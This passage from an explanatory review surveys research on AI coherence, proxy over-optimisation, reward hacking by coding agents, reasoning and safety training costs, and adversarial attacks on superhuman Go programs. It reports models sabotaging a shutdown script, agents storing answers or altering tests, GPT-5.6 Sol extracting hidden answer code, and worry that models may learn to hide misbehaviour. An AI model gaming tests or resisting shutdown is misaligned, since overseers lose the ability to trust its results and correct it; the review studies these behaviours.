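Even a perfect imitation of the optimiser would probably have high error-incoherence. An optimiser limited to fixed-length steps can't settle exactly on the lowest point, so it keeps stepping past it. If its final positions are spread evenly around that point, almost all of its very small error is variance. Larger networks may therefore have approached high error-incoherence because they copied the optimiser more accurately.

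### What the researchers changed after criticism

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* mainly objects to the word "incoherence". In its example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 makes tiny errors but has an error-incoherence of almost 1. In ordinary English, incoherence suggests confusion or a lack of purpose, and those numbers are not evidence of either. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question would have an error-incoherence of 0.

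A member of the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had studied. The researcher distinguished this from how many errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single attempt follow a pattern. In the same reply, the researcher accepted that some of the team's writing had overstated what the results meant for AI alignment, especially for superhuman AI.

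The team then revised the abstract and blog post for *The Hot Mess of AI*. The conference abstract had stated that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". The revised abstract says that their failures become more incoherent, and it gives the measure a more specific name, "error-incoherence". The revised blog post describes the link with longer tasks as the most robust finding.

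The changes removed only part of the problem. Hägele and colleagues kept the old wording in one results heading, and they still predict in the abstract that future AI will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They infer this claim about goals from the make-up of errors on tests.

### When varied answers are a sign of incoherence

A perfectly coherent model can also give different answers to the same question. Graham and colleagues identify two reasons, ambiguity and indifference. In one experiment they discuss, models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work. This apparent self-preservation largely disappeared when other researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing. In another experiment, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices varied. When researchers added a neutral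 option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

The same doubt applies to an example from Hägele and colleagues. They asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, and it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. They chose this question because it produced some of the greatest variation. Since the model had to pick one answer, it may have had no firm preference, or it may have understood the question differently each time.

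Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions for which these excuses were less plausible, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, let it answer in its own words, and used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort the answers into incompatible positions. They calculated the entropy H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in each position, and then the effective number of positions, e^H. This number is 1 if all 20 answers agree, 2 if they split evenly between two positions, and about 1.2 if they split 19 to 1.

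The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Each model took the same position in all 20 answers on 71% to 94% of the questions.

The models that contradicted themselves most were versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained further on narrow and often harmful material. One had learned to write insecure code. It averaged about 2.4 positions per question, and when the researchers asked it 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. Another had learned individually harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. It often claimed to be Hitler when users asked who it was, and it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when they asked, "Who am I?"

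That model was as good at school mathematics as the original GPT-4.1, so extra training had made it much less coherent without changing this measure of ability. Two of the least coherent models did lose 16 and 20 percentage points in mathematics. Neither result fits the idea that greater intelligence causes instability. The way people train a model can cause it, and it may be avoidable. Mixing ordinary material into the training of two models with political leanings returned their coherence to normal, although the trial was small.

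The good results for ordinary models have limits. Developers train models to give steady answers to many questions like these, and one model did most of the judging. The results still cast doubt on the idea that larger models are generally less coherent. But the researchers switched off reasoning, or kept it low, in the models that had it, so they didn't test whether mistakes become less repeatable during long reasoning.

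### Whether the findings apply to superhuman AI

Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect more advanced AI to fail inconsistently. A language model is a dynamical system, so each thing it does depends on the state it has reached so far. Only a tiny fraction of possible dynamical systems steadily pursue one objective, so developers should not expect to get one without considerable effort.

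*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* answers that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare among all possible systems, yet developers have built them. Training searches for systems with the desired properties rather than choosing at random. A member of the team accepted the comparison and replied that developers have to work for every property they want. That is true, but it is no reason to think that consistency must become harder to achieve as intelligence increases. Developers are already working to make AI complete longer tasks, which requires reducing both kinds of error.

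The experiments are also a long way from superhuman AI. The research took place in summer 2025, the largest Qwen3 model in the size comparison had 32 billion parameters, and the largest model trained to imitate an optimiser had 5 million. A team member defended the approach by arguing that trends in small systems often continue in much larger ones and are a better guide than thought experiments. That is a fair argument when a trend is regular, but the trend with model size isn't, and the way the measure works could explain part of it.

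The link between longer work and less repeatable mistakes has held up better against the criticism. It appeared in several kinds of task and among attempts at the same question, although its cause is still unclear. On longer tasks, more of a 2025 model's failures should differ from one attempt to the next. But this doesn't show that a more intelligent model would be less steady at the same work. GPT-5.6 Sol's clustered failures in the simulated apps also show that a newer model's mistakes need not be purely random.

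Measuring error-incoherence also requires knowing the right answer. Hägele and colleagues could measure bias because their benchmarks had answer keys, software tests or a known lowest point. On other tasks, developers may train a model towards an objective that differs from what they want. The researchers treat that difference as a separate part of bias and worry that it will come to dominate as more capable models reduce their other errors. A model could then have almost no variance and follow its training objective almost perfectly, but consistently do something its developers don't want.

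## What training on one measure does to the behaviour it leaves out

Developers often can't measure exactly what they want from a model, so they train it on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a test score. Similarly, when a school judges its teachers only by exam results, they improve some of their teaching, but they also drill past papers and neglect whatever the exam leaves out. Training on a proxy could make a model better at what developers measure and less reliable at everything else, even if intelligence itself had no drawbacks.

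### Why optimising a proxy helps at first and then does harm

Companies that train chatbots often ask people which of two answers is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, and use its scores to train the chatbot. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and it makes mistakes.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a developer optimises a proxy too hard. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

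The simplest method they tested was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far this moves the model from its starting point, the researchers used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of different outputs have changed. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. They defined the distance d as its square root, and found that the change in true quality, R, followed a simple curve:

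R = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the harm grows. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| Distance from the starting model | Change in true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 5 and returns to its starting level at d = 10. The proxy score tends to keep rising throughout, so a developer who looked only at that score would see steady progress. The invented values show the shape of the curve, not realistic distances. The researchers used up to 60,000 answers per question, which corresponds to a distance of about 3.2. Reaching a distance of 5 would take about 200 billion answers.

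For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself instead of selecting among its answers, the curve was R = d(α − β ln d). This curve also rises and then falls, but returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak rather than twice.

Two kinds of error in the reward model help explain the shape, the first of which is random. Some answers get a high score by luck, so choosing the highest-scoring answer selects partly for luck. If true quality and luck vary equally and are both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of quality. This slows the improvement but can't reverse it.

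The second kind of error appears when the model starts producing answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the original data, the reward model may give high scores to any long answer. Optimisation then lengthens answers well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error is the main cause of the fall in quality.

### How better proxies delay the harm

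Over-optimisation was less severe with reward models that were larger or trained on more data, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were of little use. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers also calculated that retraining the reward model on fresh judgements k times during training would add βd ln k to the final quality, assuming α and β stayed the same each time.

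The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences and found the same rise and fall.

More preference data gives diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the possible gain grows roughly with √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation has no more information to use. If data is the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling ln M, for example by going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

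Their proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, so judging one answer gives no information about answers nobody has compared. A reward model that learned why people preferred an answer might escape this limit. But the formula also fitted experiments with real reward models, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The largest of these reward models had 4 billion parameters, and the gold model had 70 billion.

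Size alone doesn't make a reward model hard to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters, using pairs that contained a good answer and one designed to exploit the scoring. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse on most types of exploit than some much smaller models. Gao and colleagues compared reward models of different sizes trained in the same way, while the models in *HARVE* came from different developers and differed in their training, so the two findings don't conflict.

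### Whether more capable models exploit a flawed reward more

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger, more capable model was better at finding flaws in its reward. True quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both, and the gap between proxy score and true quality was about the same. But they tested only these two sizes, and they warned that the trend might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

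Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that greater capability could worsen the effects of a flawed reward. They built nine flawed rewards for agents that controlled traffic, set pandemic restrictions, gave insulin to a diabetic patient or played a video game. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents improved on the flawed one, and in four of those five the fall was sudden.

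In one traffic task, the true aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward was average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto a motorway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which can raise the average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 80 km/h. If it never merges, nine travel at 100 km/h and one stands still, so the average rises to 90 km/h even though one driver never arrives.

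The researchers warn that sudden changes like this are hard to foresee, because a developer who tested only the smaller networks would have had no reason to worry. Greater capability did no harm in the other four cases. In the video game, one reward was for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true aim was a high score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and also scored more points. The effect of greater capability therefore depended on whether the best way to earn the reward also served the true aim.

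Later work also linked larger models to both more and less cheating. In one environment that *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied, visible cheating appeared only in models large enough to predict what the scoring program would accept. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, larger models cheated less, as did models with a better-designed reward. Combining the two helped most, but a model with 32 billion parameters and the better reward still had a cheating rate of 11.9%.

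These results make sense if a model exploits the reward when that is easier than doing the task. Greater capability makes both easier, so it can reduce cheating on tasks the model learns to do properly and increase cheating where the model finds a loophole but the task is still too hard. Similarly, *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that learned to cheat during training began to do so around the time their true performance stopped rising or started to fall.

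### Reward hacking by coding agents

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. It is easiest to study in programming, because developers often reward coding agents for writing programs that pass automatic tests. An agent can pass by solving the problem, but it may also be able to pass by storing the expected answers or altering the tests.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard programming problems with test files they could read and edit. On the 145 problems with sound tests, three commercial agents stored answers or tampered with the tests in at most about 2% of cases. On the other nine, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the rules of the problem, and the agents stored answers in two, three and four cases. Nine problems are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference suggests that agents cheat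 more when the tests are faulty.

Across ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Gabor and colleagues found no clear trend in reward hacking over time, though the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models as they became more capable. The researchers caution that the test problems stayed the same while the models improved, so the newer models may instead be hacking on harder problems.

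In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 30 larger projects, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature, such as searching a database or sorting the results. Hidden tests combined these features, as a real user would. The researchers defined the "reward hacking gap" as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

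All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for more capable models, though it never disappeared, and larger in bigger projects. For every tenfold increase in the amount of code, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded grew by about 27 percentage points. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

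The gap between visible and hidden test scores includes honest mistakes as well as cheating. One agent clearly cheated by writing 2,900 lines of code that did little more than look up the expected answers. But an agent that builds each feature in good faith and fails to make them work together will also have a large gap. Because every model passed nearly all the visible tests, the gap is close to the share of hidden tests failed. The finding that stronger models have smaller gaps therefore mostly shows that they write better programs.

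In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) looked instead at what agents did while working on 20 difficult tasks. Nearly all of the eight models in the main comparison sometimes searched for a finished solution rather than working one out, even though Gui had removed any solutions they could have found. They did this mostly on the hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately, never did this.

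Gui argues that the searching is not a sign of intelligence but a habit the models learned because solutions were available during their training. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because the study didn't examine how the companies trained these models. The result for Opus 4.8 does show that a highly capable model needn't behave this way, at least on these tasks.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games and found that most cheated more as the games got harder. Telling them to obey the rules reduced cheating but didn't end it. Models that could remember earlier games tended to keep cheating once they had started.

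Teaching a model good values first may not be enough either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained versions of an open OpenAI model to have a particular character, then rewarded them on coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The character training didn't prevent reward hacking. This suggests that a developer also has to fix the reward, because later training can override what a model learned earlier.

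### How cheating changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

Reward hacking also makes capability harder to measure. When METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited faults in the test environment or broke the rules of the task. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The table shows how far the estimate moved with METR's treatment of these attempts:

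| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates capability if the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success overstates capability if it could not. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

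GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two steadiest models in the simulated apps described earlier, so a model can be consistent on ordinary tasks and still cheat often when a test allows it. METR notes that the wording of its instructions may have affected how often the model cheated.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR's concern also applies to the falling rate of reward hacking among Anthropic's models, which is good news only if the methods for detecting cheating have kept up with the models.

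### What reasoning training did to other behaviour

Training that rewards correct answers can also change a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't cheat. Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with answers that a program can check. This has made the models much better at mathematics and science, but it teaches them little about what to do when a question has no answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including many that a careful person would decline to answer. Some of these left out necessary information, some rested on a false premise, and some had answers that nobody knows. Training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at recognising when not to answer, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which reasoning models get most of their training. Larger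 models were hardly better than smaller ones at recognising questions they shouldn't answer.

Models may still be able to tell when a question is unanswerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable, but often didn't act on this information. Training may therefore have changed how the models used the information without destroying it, which would make the damage easier to repair. The same study proposes a way to make models decline more often.

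*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found a similar decline in instruction-following when it tested models on mathematics problems with constraints on how to answer. Models that were trained to reason, or that reasoned for longer, often obeyed the constraints less well. The paper concludes that models often become less controllable as they become more intelligent.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Suppose a user asks for a solution in French, but training has rewarded only the final number. The model gets the same reward if it answers in English, so it has had no practice in solving the problem and following the request together. The results show what this kind of training does to a skill it doesn't reward, but not what would happen if the reward also depended on following the instructions.

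Instructions about reasoning may be harder to follow. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether open reasoning models would follow instructions about the language, format or length of their reasoning. Even the best model complied less than 25% of the time, and compliance fell further on harder problems. The researchers have begun to test remedies, including extra training on examples of reasoning that follows instructions. These figures come from open models available in 2025, and developers have had time since to work on the problem.

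### Why most tests reward guessing

The usual way of scoring tests helps explain why models answer questions they should decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student taking a difficult exam. If a right answer earns one point and both wrong answers and blanks earn nothing, the student should always guess, because even a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One leaves the other 30 blank and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six right and scores 76, so it ranks higher despite making 24 false statements.

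Most leading benchmarks give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight of them, including GPQA, SWE-bench and the harder successor to MMLU.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a model with probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t, so answering is worthwhile only then.

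| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of one point, the cautious model in the example still scores 70, but the guessing model drops from 76 to 52. The examiner can choose a higher threshold for medical advice than for a pub quiz.

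Kalai and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks should change their scoring, because developers would go on competing for high scores on them even if new tests of honesty were added. This part of the problem comes from people's choices, not from any limit on intelligence. But better scoring wouldn't remove every false statement. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors first arise because a model can't distinguish some facts from falsehoods, and that later training doesn't teach it to admit this because of the scoring. A penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. A model that is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time will still answer when the confidence threshold is 90%.

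### Training for accuracy and calibration together

Developers can train a model to better judge how likely it is to be right by including its stated confidence in the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model give both an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. The answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the reward is that score minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between q and the answer's score. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

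If the model's true chance of being right is p, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. If that chance is 60%, claiming certainty earns 0.20 on average, while stating 60% earns 0.36. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², which rises as the model becomes more accurate. Accuracy and calibration don't compete, because the model can always earn more by improving either one.

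The same reward also favours discrimination, which had improved less than calibration in Rabanser and colleagues' tests of agents. Suppose a model is always right on half the questions and has a 20% chance of being right on each of the others, so it is right 60% of the time. If it states 60% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated and its average reward is 0.36. If it states 100% on the questions it always gets right and 20% on the others, its average reward is 0.52.

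A badly chosen reward for honesty about confidence could teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. The proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards* requires a scoring rule that limits how large the penalty can be. A common alternative, which uses the logarithm of the stated confidence, has no such limit. With that rule, a model with a 50% chance of being right could expect about −0.19 points if it stated its confidence honestly, but it could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it.

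In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the combined reward improved both calibration and accuracy. This is good evidence that the usual reward, not learning to reason, damages calibration. *RL-ARC* (2026) aims more modestly to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which allows for a small loss of accuracy in practice even though the mathematics doesn't require one. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares the Brier reward with another way of scoring uncertainty, so researchers haven't yet settled on the best method.

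These methods also need a way to check whether an answer is right, which open-ended work often lacks. If the checker makes mistakes, the model learns to predict what the checker will accept rather than what is true.

### What safety training costs

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, such as questions about how to make weapons. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined the effect of this safety training on a model already trained to reason. The reasoning training had improved the model's reasoning but made it less safe. The safety training restored its safety but removed some of its reasoning ability, a loss the researchers called the safety tax.

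*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a reasoning model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. If a model solves 70% of a set of mathematics problems before safety training and 62% afterwards, the tax is eight percentage points. If it solves 70% or more afterwards, there is no tax.

How much reasoning ability a model loses in safety training seems to depend largely on how developers do the training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss to examples of safe behaviour that other models or people wrote in a style unlike the model's own. According to the paper, training on these examples changes how the model reasons in general, not only how it handles dangerous requests. The paper also describes earlier remedies, such as protecting the parts of the network that matter most for reasoning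 from change. *SAVeR²* instead rewards safe behaviour that a program can verify and selects training examples of moderate difficulty.

The loss of safety during reasoning training may also be reversible. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) studied two small models in DeepSeek's R1 family. When the researchers removed neurons associated with reasoning, the models gave fewer harmful answers, but removing neurons at random made no difference. They conclude that reasoning had masked the safety training without erasing it. The damaged models may instead have been less able to work out a harmful answer. Removing the neurons wouldn't be a practical remedy anyway, because developers want to keep the reasoning.

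*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a better test, because it tries to restore safety without removing anything. Its method, SafeThink, steers a model during the first few steps of its reasoning. Models using SafeThink were harder to trick into harmful answers than models using the other methods tested, and their accuracy stayed about the same on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. One benchmark can't rule out losses elsewhere, but the result shows that this kind of safety doesn't require a large loss of reasoning ability.

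*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two from OpenAI and one from the Qwen family. This shows that a model can be good at reasoning and safer than most models without it, but it doesn't prove that reasoning made these three safer, because they differ from the others in many other ways. The study also found that further training, or training a model to copy another one, could weaken safety.

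*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier remedies reduced the loss of general ability, but a slight loss remained. The survey's definition includes the claim that safety training will "inevitably" sacrifice performance, which assumes that the loss can't be avoided. The small loss that remains after a few years of work may reflect a real limit or imperfect methods. Developers could test whether a limited training budget is to blame by giving a model extra training in both safety and reasoning.

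However good its training, a model that refuses to help design a weapon will complete fewer of the tasks that someone might set it, so a test that counted those tasks would show a loss of capability. Developers accept that loss on purpose. A model can also lose capability by refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Developers can avoid this by training it on both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar, and rewarding it for telling them apart.

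## Weaknesses that remain in systems of superhuman skill

Training can leave gaps in an AI system's skill that stay hidden until someone looks for them. The board game Go is the clearest test of whether highly skilled systems still have such gaps, because Go programs have been much stronger than any human for years and every game has a definite result. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

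KataGo, the strongest free Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches through possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its losses. While planning, it could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but it had no access to the network's inner workings. It started with random moves against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it began to win.

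The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

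Training a new attacker against the patched program exposed a more serious weakness. This attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring and captured it. The trick also worked without the patch:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

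KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The extra search helped, but KataGo still lost most games at 10 million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many.

The attacker was a poor player. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. A single scale of playing strength can't describe these results because they form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

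KataGo did not detect that its ring of stones was in danger. It typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned to use local patterns to assess whether a group was safe, which didn't work for large rings.

People could use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

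### Why average strength doesn't protect against an opponent

A program's average strength depends on how well it plays in the positions that ordinary games reach, while its worst-case strength depends on how well it plays in the positions an opponent can steer it into. Suppose a program always loses once it has formed a ring, but rings appear in only one in 100,000 ordinary games. Removing this weakness would raise its usual win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. But an opponent who can get it to form a ring in 97 of 100 games will win at least 97 of them.

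Self-play does little to remove such a weakness. The program seldom reaches the relevant positions, and when it does, its opponent is a copy of itself that may also miss the danger. If the copy doesn't attack the ring, the program doesn't lose and has nothing to learn from.

In theory, idealised self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and real training covers only a tiny fraction of them. Self-play trains a program to beat players like itself, which is a proxy for beating every opponent.

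### Three defences and the attacks that got past them

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with dangerous rings. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The attacker still used a ring, but slightly differently.

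Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence further in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and added two of their own. First, they trained KataGo and the attacker in alternation for nine rounds. Second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

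| Defence | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|
| Practice with rings, KataGo of December 2023 | 27% |
| Practice with rings, KataGo of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research organisation FAR.AI's account of the work. The researchers used different attackers in December and May, so the figures don't show that KataGo became weaker over that period.

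Practice with rings made the original attack almost useless, but it didn't protect KataGo against new ones. One new attacker, which didn't need a ring, made KataGo give away two stones for no reason in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier position stopped it from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. It won less often when KataGo searched more.

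The nine-round defence gave partial protection. In each round the program learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time, and it stayed strong against earlier ones. All nine attackers used rings, but they varied the rings' size, position and the stones inside them. These changes make little difference to a human, but they were enough to fool the program again. A separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended program, won 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

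The transformer tested whether the convolutional network had caused the weakness. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it without new training. Further training raised this to the 78% in the table, even though the transformer program was also searching much more. However, this isn't quite a test of superhuman skill, because the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates the program just short of superhuman, although it won two of three games against professionals.

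Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is now a likely cause. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*). On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' attacker, the convolutional network had a 70% probability of being fooled by the attack. This suggests the problem may be a lack of dangerous rings in the training games, whoever played them.

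The second network mixed convolutional and transformer layers, and its probability of falling for the attack was only 24%. It also played better Go, winning 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo opponents, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. The change of design therefore improved both capability and robustness. But Ju and colleagues used existing games and didn't train a new attacker, and the earlier defences failed when new attackers were trained against them.

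The same thing can happen outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker trained against a program that helps correct errors in quantum computers. Training the program further reduced successful attacks on its main weak point by 96%, but a new attacker found another weak point. The program's ordinary accuracy fell from about 96% to 94.5%.

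### A problem in which accuracy and robustness must conflict

That small loss of accuracy is common when developers train programs to resist attack. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that it is unavoidable in one artificial problem.

A program must label each example +1 or −1. One dependable feature matches the label 95% of the time. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each a random number that averages +0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1, with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. To get the highest ordinary accuracy, the program should therefore rely on the weak features.

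Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06. The dependable feature is always +1 or −1, so this can't change its sign. But it can move the average of the weak features from +0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse, so that the average points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time.

The program's difficulty is deciding what to do when the dependable feature and the weak ones disagree. Without an attacker, a disagreement nearly always means that the dependable feature is wrong. With an attacker, it nearly always means that the weak features are wrong. The two situations look the same to the program. Let p be the chance that the dependable feature is right, and q the share of disagreements in which the program sides with the weak features. Ignoring the 0.1% of cases in which the weak features mislead by chance:

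ordinary accuracy = p + (1 − p)q

accuracy under attack = p(1 − q)

| How often the program sides with the weak features | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95% | 95% |
| 20% of disagreements | 96% | 76% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 99% | 19% |
| Always | 100% | 0% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no program can avoid the trade-off in this problem, however much training data it has. If ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, accuracy under attack is at most δ × p/(1 − p), which is 19δ when p is 95%.

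*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack doesn't produce adversarial examples under the paper's definition. If the dependable feature already points to the wrong label, for instance, the attack makes the rest of the evidence point there too, so nobody could be expected to answer correctly. The paper acknowledges that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

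The theorem also assumes a fixed set of features. If a more capable system found a dependable feature that was right 99% of the time, it could be 99% accurate with or without an attacker. So even if every system faces a trade-off of this kind, a more intelligent one might face a milder version.

### Why real images may not force the conflict

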